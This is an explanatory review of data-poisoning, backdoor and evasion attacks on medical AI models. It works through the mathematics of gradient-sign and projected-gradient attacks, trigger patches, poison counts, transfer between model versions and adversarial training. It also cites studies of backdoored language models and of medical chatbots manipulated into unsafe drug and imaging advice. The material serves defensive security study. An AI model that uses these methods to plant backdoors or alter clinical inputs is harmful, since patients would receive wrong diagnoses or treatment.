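# Data poisoning and evasion attacks on medical AI models, and the difficulty of defending successive versions at scale

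## Clinical models and the two ways to attack them

Clinical machine-learning models use patterns in earlier cases to estimate something about a patient, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung or which drug suits a condition. An attacker can make such a model go wrong in two ways. *Data poisoning* adds or changes some of the cases the model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. An *evasion attack* alters the X-ray, heart tracing or text given to the model, without changing the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage.

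Developers retrain and replace clinical models, and the training data can include millions of records. So it matters whether anyone can find a few planted records among them, whether attacks and defences carry over from one release to the next, and how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary inputs when it is hardened against attack.

### Four kinds of clinical model

Researchers usually study attacks on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Each training record is a picture with a label, such as "melanoma" or "benign", and after deployment the model receives new pictures without labels. For *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers: one for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for melanoma in skin photographs, and one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays.

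Signal models process measurements taken over time. An electrocardiogram model, for example, trains on traces of the heart's electrical activity labeled with diagnoses, then takes new traces as input. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes adversarial attacks as small changes that keep an input's meaning but cause massive errors. For an electrocardiogram, that would mean a cardiologist reads the same rhythm before and after the change.

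Models of health-record data work on tables. Each training record is a row with a patient's age, laboratory results and diagnosis codes, plus an outcome such as readmission. When the model makes a prediction, its input is a row whose outcome is not yet known. A slight change is harder to define for a row than for a picture, because a diagnosis code is either present or absent. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoning attacks on health-care tables in only one line.

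The terms "data poisoning" and "evasion" are harder to apply to medical language models, whose training data and inputs are more varied. Depending on the stage of training, a training record can be a web page or journal article, a question paired with a good answer, or a human rating of the model's replies. The input is everything the model is given when it replies, which often includes documents that other software has just fetched from a database. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) uses "knowledge poisoning" for planting malicious content among the documents to be fetched, but the model receives these documents as input and does not train on them. The NIST taxonomy separates control over fetched documents from control over training data, and data poisoning in the strict sense covers only training records. NIST also classifies hostile prompts separately from evasion attacks,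 although both change only the input.

### One chest X-ray classifier, from archive to retraining

Finlayson and colleagues built their pneumothorax classifier using ChestX-Ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays. They used images labeled "pneumothorax" as cases and images labeled "no finding" as controls, and dropped from the controls any patient who had received both labels. Many hospital projects avoid paying radiologists to label every image. Instead, they usually use software to extract the label from the written report that accompanies the scan, as Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) describe in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*.

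Poisoning happens at this stage. A *poisoned record* is one image, note, document or data row that an attacker has planted or altered in the training data. Where labels come from reports, a false report corrupts a record just as a doctored image does.

Next comes training. Finlayson and colleagues split the patients at random, about 85% for training and 15% for testing. Their network was not blank: it was a ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. That general first round is *pretraining*, and continuing on a smaller, specific set of data is *fine-tuning*. Both usually work by gradient descent. A network contains millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a loss function scores how far the network's predictions lie from the labels. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change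 would raise that score, and the training program moves each weight a little the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_{\text{old}}, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ the loss, $x$ the image, $y$ its label and $\eta$ the step size, 0.001 in this case. The formula treats true and false labels alike, so a poisoned record updates the weights just as a clean one does. The supplier of the pretrained network could also have tampered with its weights, which NIST calls model poisoning.

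Testing on the held-back 15% gives limited protection because those images come from the same archive. A random split should send about 15 of every 100 planted records there, and their false labels then count as right answers. External validation avoids this by using data from a source the developers have not used, but Kulkarni and colleagues note that only a fraction of published studies report it. Even external validation can miss a *backdoor*, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*, such as a small patch in the corner of an X-ray. The model gives normal results on X-rays without the patch, whichever hospital they come from.

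Evasion becomes possible once a hospital starts using the classifier. The attacker changes an X-ray before it reaches the classifier, creating an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly and deliberately to cause an error. Researchers limit the alteration with a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which for images is commonly the most that any one pixel may change. Finlayson and colleagues stress that this attacker needs only a way to submit data, not access to the model or the computers that run it. The attack affects only the altered input because it doesn't change the model's weights.

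The classifier's performance decays over time as the hospital buys new scanners, its patients grow older and its routines change. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend checking the deployed model against a human-labelled sample, and retraining or fine-tuning it on the most recent data when performance drops below a threshold. Each release that differs from the last by retraining, fine-tuning, new data or a new architecture is a new *model version*.

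An adversarial example made for the old version of a model may or may not fool the new one. Poisoned training data is more likely to affect later versions, because a developer who retrains from scratch discards the old weights but keeps the images, including the planted records. If the developer fine-tunes the old version instead, the new one inherits its weights, and deleting the records does not by itself remove what the model learned from them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived later fine-tuning. They also observe that in the known real-world poisoning cases, the attackers planted their records after a first release, expecting the next update to use them.

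### Measuring a wrong answer

Kulkarni and colleagues give a worked example with 100 scans, 10 of which show the disease. The classifier flags 15 scans, 5 with the disease and 10 without it.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of diseased scans that the classifier flags | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Specificity | share of healthy scans that it clears | 80 of 90, or 89% |
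| Precision | share of flagged scans that really show disease | 5 of 15, or 33% |
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | 85 of 100, or 85% |

An attacker who wants a model to miss disease tries to lower its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects. When the disease is rare, this barely lowers overall accuracy. If 10% of scans show disease, for example, a classifier that misses half of them can still be 85% accurate, and a program that cleared every scan would be 90% accurate.

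Security research adds its own measures. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on inputs altered by a particular attack within a particular perturbation budget, and it means little unless both are stated. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A well-made backdoor achieves a high attack success rate while barely changing clean accuracy.

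The *poisoning rate* is the share of training records that are poisoned. It can be tiny even when the number of poisoned records is not. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) imagine 250 planted images in a set of a million, a rate of 0.025%. They argue that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records, not the rate. If that is right, a bigger archive does not protect a model by diluting the poisoned records, but the claim needs checking against the experiments for each kind of model.

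### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

Finlayson and colleagues describe the financial motives for attacking clinical models. What an American provider earns for a patient often depends on the diagnosis codes in the record, and insurers often require a specific test result before they reimburse a claim. In 2018 they thought it almost inevitable that insurers would also come to require an algorithm's confirmation. Anyone who could manipulate the algorithm's output could then influence the payment. A provider may gain from a false finding, and an insurer from a missed one. Drug trials create a similar incentive, because regulators increasingly accept medical images as evidence that a drug works. The same paper cites an estimate of $1.67 billion for the median revenue of a cancer drug four years after approval.

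An attacker can directly manipulate a language model's recommendations. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports attacks that made models recommend ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models could also give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions, which makes the errors harder for non-specialists to catch. According to the paper, pharmaceutical companies and health-care providers are among those who might exploit this. Abtahi and colleagues add motives that have little to do with money, such as sabotaging an institution or harming a particular population.

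NIST would class most of these attacks as integrity violations, in which the model keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants. An availability attack degrades the model for everyone, and developers can usually spot it because standard performance measures fall. Attacks that extract patient data from a model are a separate subject.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the target model's weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker doesn't know them and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. *Grey-box* attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and Vassilev and colleagues justify them mainly as a test of the worst case. But a black-box attacker can develop an attack on a *surrogate model* that they control,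 then try it on the target. *Transferability* is the degree to which this works. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that medical models are vulnerable to transferred attacks, because nearly all the successful medical image models they knew of were fine-tuned from the same few pretrained networks.

An *adaptive attacker* also knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. The defence discussed most often is *adversarial training*, in which the developer computes adversarial examples against the model during training and trains it on them with their correct labels.

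Poisoning requires some control over the training data, and evasion requires some control over the input. A backdoor normally requires both, because the trigger has to appear in the poisoned records and again in the input. The attacker doesn't need to control the input if the trigger occurs naturally, as a trait of one group of patients would. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker can plant images but cannot choose their labels, which others assign. Abtahi and colleagues think the most likely poisoner is an insider whose ordinary work adds records to the archive.

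### Attacks, honest mistakes and changing patients

Clinical data contain errors even without an attacker. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the finding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another study, radiologists reached consensus on 41.8% of readings at first and on 96.8% after discussing the disputed ones. A label that looks wrong is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by altering only borderline images, where even experts would struggle to establish the true diagnosis.

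Changes in the patient population can also look like an attack, even when nobody has tampered with the model or the data. If the disease in the worked example fell from 10% of scans to 1%, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then in 1,000 scans it would flag 5 of the 10 diseased and about 110 of the 990 healthy. Its precision would drop from 33% to about 4%.

A backdoor is hardest to distinguish from a shortcut that the model learned by accident. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier, trained on data from two hospitals, that relied on the difference in pneumonia rates between them instead of the relevant signs in the lungs. A backdoor similarly lets a feature with no bearing on the disease change the prediction. It is an attack because someone put it there deliberately, but that intent can't be determined from the model's weights. Vassilev and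 colleagues cite a related result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a scenario in which a poisoned model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups, and for years everyone attributes the errors to a familiar health-care disparity.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove, under stated assumptions, that an attack must succeed or that a defence must reduce accuracy. Such a proof applies in practice only as far as a hospital's network and patients fit those assumptions, and often they fit only loosely.

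In experiments, researchers alter the images or plant the records themselves, so they know exactly which ones are false and can measure success precisely. But these experiments start with the attacker already holding the X-ray file or the training set, so they don't show how hard it would be to get that access in a working hospital. Comparisons across models are also limited, because two architectures trained side by side are only a stand-in for two successive releases of a product. Tests of detection methods and adversarial training cover only the attacks the testers tried. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another broke 13 defences with attacks designed around them.

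Threat analyses do consider the hospital, but they lack measurements. Abtahi and colleagues built eight scenarios, which they describe as projections rather than documented incidents, and rated their confidence as medium in five and low in three. Field reports concern real events, but only those that somebody noticed. The poisoning cases in the NIST taxonomy involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of them medical. *SoK*, a survey of security research on health-care AI by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), found the work very unevenly spread across clinical settings and types of attacker. Some kinds of model may therefore have few reported weaknesses because few people have looked for them.

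## Theory of the attacks: how altered inputs and poisoned records change a prediction

An evasion attack changes a model's input, while a poisoning attack changes its weights through the records it trains on. Researchers write both as optimisation problems in which the attacker tries to raise some quantity within a limit. Evasion is the much easier problem, because the model already exists and the attacker only has to search around one input.

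### Evasion as a search for the worst allowed change

Training lowers the loss by moving the weights. The evasion attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by moving the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ the image and $y$ its correct label. The change $\delta$ has one number per pixel, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among them. The attacker may therefore alter every pixel, as long as none changes by more than ε. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for medical images, and counts the result as an adversarial example only if the model's answer is then wrong. The loss is a proxy for a wrong answer, since it can rise considerably before the answer changes.

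The pixel limit is one of many possible limits on an attacker. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lets the attacker choose from any specified set of permitted changes. For a health record, that set might be the diagnosis codes a billing clerk could plausibly add.

Nobody can try every combination of changes to thousands of pixels, but the gradient offers a shortcut. The calculation that gives the training program a direction for each weight can also give the attacker a direction for each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the *fast gradient sign method*, which takes a single step:

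$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, +1 or −1, and discards its size. Each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker loses nothing by changing them all by the full ε, even those that hardly matter. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, or a surrogate model whose gradient is similar enough.

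### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier reads a chest X-ray of 100 × 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score $s$, and converts the score to a probability of disease with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. All 10,000 weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The change in brightness, ε, is also 0.01, which is two or three grey levels in an ordinary image file with 256 levels.

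The attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight and darkens each pixel that has a negative one. Every pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and none of them cancel:

$$\Delta s = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

A patient whose score was −0.5 now has a score of +0.5. The predicted probability of disease rises from about 38% to about 62%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold changes its prediction from no disease to disease.

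Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule. With $n$ pixels and an average weight size of $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, while the total grows with the number of pixels. An image of 200 × 200 pixels with the same average weight would allow a shift of 4.0. (The rule depends on that average holding steady. If the weights shrank in proportion as the image grew, the total would not grow at all.)

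Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because about half the pixel changes raise it and half lower it. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore work well on images from a noisy scanner and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size. For the same reason, training on noisy images gives poor protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified at least 86% of the images that the fast gradient sign method produced.

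For a linear classifier, the single step is exactly the worst change the budget allows. It raised the error rate of one linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was 0.25, far larger than in the worked example, but the original digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the argument extends to them. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it extends a long way, because designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly. A network with simple units divides the space of possible images into regions and behaves linearly inside each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its altered version would lie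 in the same region. They did not, and the network bent more along the attack's direction than along random ones. A deep network therefore does not act as one large linear classifier near each image. Many small changes can still reinforce one another along a curved path, but the formula $\varepsilon m n$ can't predict how far a deep network's score will move.

### From one step to many

If the network bends, the gradient computed at the original image soon goes out of date. *Projected gradient descent* deals with this by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh each time:

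$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to that limit. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) Wiedeman and Wang used 20 steps of $\varepsilon/10$ each to attack heart tracings in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*. Without the projection, a point on the trace that moved in the same direction at every step would end up $2\varepsilon$ from its original value.

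Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though a few isolated, much worse images might exist. A classifier that withstands projected gradient descent has therefore passed a strong test, but it may still fail on other allowed changes. Their images were handwritten digits and small photographs, so the result may not hold for medical scans. Adversarial training uses the same maximisation to look for weights that keep the worst loss low.

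Heart tracings also show that ε is a poor guide to whether a clinician would notice a change. According to Wiedeman and Wang, ordinary projected gradient descent leaves square-edged steps that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues removed these by smoothing the change with bell-shaped filters of several widths at every iteration of the search. The altered traces then looked plausible and still fooled the model. Screening for jagged traces would therefore catch only the unsmoothed attack.

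Both methods compute a new change for each patient. A *universal perturbation* is a single fixed change that fools the model when added to almost any input. To find one, the attacker maximises the average loss over many inputs, with the same $\delta$ for all of them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

In the linear example, the best change depends only on the signs of the weights, so the same faint pattern adds 1.0 to every patient's score and turns every score between −1 and 0 positive. The effect is a little smaller when pixels are already close to pure black or white. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so a single pattern has to be a compromise across images. But the attacker can prepare it once, and the software that adds it to each scan needs no access to the model.

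### Poisoning as one problem inside another

A poisoner can't adjust the weights directly. They choose records, someone else trains a model on them, and only then does the effect appear. Written out, the problem has two levels:

$$\max_{D_p} \; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \, L(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest loss on the clean records $D_{\text{clean}}$ and the poisoned records $D_p$ together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_p$ so that the resulting model scores highly on $A$, a measure of whatever the attacker wants.

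*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, distinguishes two such measures. An attacker who wants errors of any kind sets $A$ to the model's loss on clean records. An attacker who wants particular errors relabels a set of test records with the wrong answers they want, then looks for poison that makes the model's predictions match those labels. For a backdoor, $A$ has to increase with wrong answers when the trigger is present and with right answers when it is absent.

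Poisoned records take much more computation to test than altered inputs. Twenty gradient calculations were enough to attack a heart tracing, but a poisoner who wanted to compare a thousand candidate sets of records would, in principle, have to train a thousand models. For older and simpler kinds of model, the best weights satisfy a known equation, which the attacker can use instead of training. Neural networks rarely allow this. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) describes their inner problem, finding the weights that training would produce, as usually intractable, and most methods only approximate it. Back-gradient descent, for example, simulates a few steps of training and works backwards through them to calculate how a change in a poisoned record would have altered the result. An attacker without the hospital's clean records can prepare the poison on substitute data and a surrogate model,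 as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) explains.

This protects a hospital less than it seems to, because the attacker needs only a poison that works, not the best possible one. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most other poisoning methods as rules of thumb for the same two-level problem. One such method is to put a patch on some images and give them a false label. The attacker does no optimisation, because the developer's own training program connects the patch to the label.

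### Kinds of poisoning

*Label flipping* changes the diagnosis attached to an X-ray, for instance from "pneumothorax" to "no finding", without altering the image. If the attacker flips labels at random, the errors partly cancel and the model's accuracy may barely drop. Choosing the labels carefully does more damage, but *Wild Patterns Reloaded* notes that finding the best set to flip is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

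In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters the image, but the diagnosis attached to it is correct. Suppose someone adds a faint mark to X-rays that show a collapsed lung. A radiologist labels them correctly, and the model may learn to associate the mark with the disease. Checking the labels would not reveal the tampering. The attack is harder to carry out, though, because the model can already predict the label from the real signs in the lung and so gains less from learning the mark.

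A *backdoor* attack can use false or correct labels. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) require a successful backdoor to make the model give the attacker's answer on nearly all inputs that carry the trigger, while keeping the model's expected loss on clean inputs within a bound.

*Untriggered false knowledge* mainly concerns language models. The attacker plants documents that present a false medical claim as fact, such as that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, and the model repeats the claim to anyone who asks. The attacker needs no access to the later conversation. An ordinary test can expose the falsehood if it includes the right question, but a test for a backdoor must include the trigger.

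### When clean records dilute the poison

Whether a bigger archive protects a model depends largely on what its clean records contain. Suppose an attacker plants 250 X-rays labeled "pneumothorax", each with the same small patch in one corner, and no clean image has that patch. Every record with the patch then has the attacker's label, whether the archive holds 10,000 records or a million. Adding clean records without the patch provides no evidence against that label.

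An attacker might instead use a common feature, such as a metal marker that also appears in 5,000 clean images, 500 of which show pneumothorax. The 250 poisoned records would then make up less than 5% of the marked images and raise the share labeled as pneumothorax from 10% to about 14%. To raise it to half, the attacker would need 4,000 poisoned records. False medical knowledge often resembles this second case, since a well-known drug appears in thousands of accurate documents. A false claim about a rare disease that few people write about is closer to the first.

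In a linear model one can follow the effect weight by weight. Let $t$ be 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it is absent, let $y$ be 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the model's current probability of pneumothorax. Each record then changes the weight on the patch as follows:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(y - p)\,t$$

For every clean record $t$ is 0, so the weight does not move. For a poisoned record, it moves by about 0.0005 when the step size is 0.001, as in the pneumothorax classifier, and the model's predicted probability is 0.5. If the other weights stay fixed, raising a score from −0.5 to +0.5 takes about 2,000 such updates, or eight passes through the 250 poisoned records. One pass would raise it by only about 0.15. A backdoor can then produce this shift of 1.0 with a single feature, because training has built up a large weight on it. The evasion attacker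 needed 10,000 pixels for the same shift because each pixel's weight was so small.

In real images, the corner pixels vary a little from scan to scan, so even clean records without the patch have some influence on the weights for those pixels. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved for a class of linear models that a trigger works best in the direction where clean data vary least, because the clean records do little to constrain the weights there. An X-ray corner that is black in nearly every image would be a natural place for one. They also found that if the patch at deployment stays the same, exaggerating it in the training images helps the attack only up to a point. Beyond that point, the poisoned images become so easy to classify that they hardly change the weights. A standard image network trained on small photographs behaved the same way.

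Peinemann and colleagues proved that a single poisoned record can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and simple neural networks. If the clean data do not vary at all in the trigger's direction, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers as a clean one on every clean input, so no test on clean inputs can reveal the attack. However, in their proof for linear classifiers, the values in the poisoned record have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of clean records, and a simple check for out-of-range pixels would reject such an image. Much smaller values sufficed on the real datasets they tried, but they did not study whether the record could be detected.

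So dilution may still occur, and the attacker can pay for it with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated the price in a deliberately small model. Their data form two bell-shaped clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one cloud, shifts it by a distance $\alpha$ (the strength of the trigger) and gives it the other cloud's label. For a given success rate, when $\pi$ is small, the required strength is

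$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ for a linear model}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ for a model that learns its own features.}$$

If the number of poisoned records stays at 250 while the archive grows a hundredfold, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear model, but only about three times as strong against the feature-learning model, which is closer to a modern network. The change in clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoning rate $\pi$, so at low rates there is almost no change for an accuracy test to detect.

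This qualifies the counting example, in which the size of the archive made no difference. The results differ because the clean clouds vary in every direction, including the trigger's. Language models seem closer to the counting example, probably because an odd trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes, and that larger datasets did not require a stronger trigger.

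But the counting example leaves out that a neural network also needs enough training steps on the poisoned records to learn from them, however one-sided they are. In the same experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed, although nothing in the clean data contradicted them. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that operate software tools, reports that no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Souly and colleagues also needed more poisoned examples when they packed them densely into the same batches. They suspect that the number of successive updates matters, because a batch produces one update however many poisoned examples it contains. The counting example therefore explains a tendency but can't establish whether a given model has learned a given trigger.

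The example also doesn't explain forgetting. Souly and colleagues saw their backdoor slowly weaken with further training on clean records. In the linear model, such training would leave the backdoor untouched, because the patch had its own weight, which clean records never moved. A likely reason for the difference is that the weights in a network that respond to the trigger also help with ordinary inputs, so clean training keeps adjusting them.

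## Theory of transfer and of the cost of robustness

An attack prepared on a surrogate model, or on an old version of a hospital's model, may work on the model now in use, depending largely on what the two models have learned from their data. The accuracy that a developer gives up to make a model resist attack also depends largely on what the model has learned from its data.

### Gradient alignment

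Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack survives the move. Their attacker computes a small change on a surrogate and adds it to an input for the target. The formula limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), so some pixels may change more than others. Under this limit, the best small change to use against the surrogate points straight along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by approximately

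$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \,\|g\|\, \cos\varphi$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, $\|g\|$ is its size, and $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and the surrogate's gradient. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so $\cos\varphi = 1$. When $\cos\varphi = 0.3$, an attack built on the surrogate has 30% of the white-box effect.

The linear X-ray classifier from the previous section shows what this means for a patient. It had 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and the attacker could change each pixel by 0.01, which moved the score by 1.0. Suppose the surrogate's weights are also all the same size, but have the same sign as the target's at only 6,500 pixels. The cosine is then (6,500 − 3,500) / 10,000 = 0.3. The attack raises the target's score by 0.65 at the matching pixels and lowers it by 0.35 at the others, a net rise of 0.3. A patient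 whose score was −0.5 now has −0.2, and the predicted probability of disease goes from 38% to 45% instead of 62%. The diagnosis doesn't change. It would change for patients whose scores already lay between −0.3 and 0, and to regain the full shift of 1.0 the attacker would need a budget 3.3 times as large, or eight to nine grey levels. (With a limit on each pixel, the surviving share usually differs somewhat from the cosine. They coincide here because the weights are all the same size.)

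Even partial alignment, such as a cosine of 0.3, makes an attack far stronger than random noise, because two unrelated directions in an image of 10,000 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

The size of the gradient, $\|g\|$, depends only on the target and limits the damage any small attack can do, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Developers can shrink it with regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages large weights. Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and Android malware. Within each type of model, the more heavily regularised version withstood evasion better. The formula leaves out how much the surrogate's loss changes when it is retrained on a different sample of the same data. If the loss changes a great deal, an attack built on that surrogate may exploit quirks that the target doesn't share.

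The same derivation works for poisoning. The attacker now tries to raise the trained model's loss on clean records, and the gradient measures how altering a planted record would change that loss through its effect on the weights. Poison prepared on a surrogate works on the target to the extent that the two models' gradients align. But Demontis and colleagues studied poison that causes errors in general, not backdoors, and they computed it only on models simpler than neural networks.

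Some of their transferred poison did more damage than poison computed on the target itself, which the formula rules out because a cosine can't exceed 1. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can help the search avoid poor local optima on the target. The formula assumes small changes and a nearly linear response, but deep networks are nonlinear, so it is more useful for explaining why attacks transfer than for predicting how often one will succeed.

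A developer who holds both the old and new versions of a model can calculate the cosine between their gradients without running an attack. If the cosine is high, attacks on the old version will probably work on the new one. A low value is weaker evidence that they will fail, because a longer search may find inputs where the gradients align.

### Fragile features

Two models trained separately have no obvious reason to share a gradient direction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the reason lies in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

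$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile (or "non-robust") feature predicts the label on unaltered inputs but can stop predicting it when an attacker makes small changes to the input. Ordinary training favors any feature that predicts the label, so the model learns fragile features along with robust ones.

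Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to show that fragile features have predictive value. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new model on thousands of such pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the new model got 63.3% right when the false labels were chosen at random. When all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, it still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

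They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model, so removing fragile features from the data had achieved part of the effect of adversarial training.

This account explains transfer, because models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. In the previous section's terms, a linear model's gradient is its weights, and two models that weight the same features will have aligned gradients.

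Finlayson and colleagues suspected that attacks would transfer between medical models because developers fine-tune them from the same pretrained networks. The account by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that even a new version with a different architecture and weights trained from scratch could remain vulnerable if its developer trains it on the same archive. Ilyas and colleagues did not test clinical images, though, and they accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. These did not transfer, and a model trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), as its title indicates, disputes the account by Ilyas and colleagues. It attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Any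 rival explanation must still account for the model that learned to recognise cats from pictures of dogs.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If ordinary training rewards fragile features, the developer has to change what training rewards. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each record with the loss on the worst allowed alteration of it:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

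The inner maximisation is the evasion attack from the previous section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. A feature that the attacker can reverse within the budget now raises the loss, so the model learns to rely on it less.

The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner problem, which is to find the altered images that the model handles worst. An ordinary update needs one gradient calculation for each batch of images. With ten steps of projected gradient descent, the program makes ten calculations to find the altered images and one more to update the weights, so a one-day training run takes about eleven days. The altered images can't be saved and reused because they are the worst ones only for the current weights. For the same reason, a developer who retrains from scratch must repeat the full computation for each version. Researchers have reduced the number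 of steps, but the model then trains against a weaker attack.

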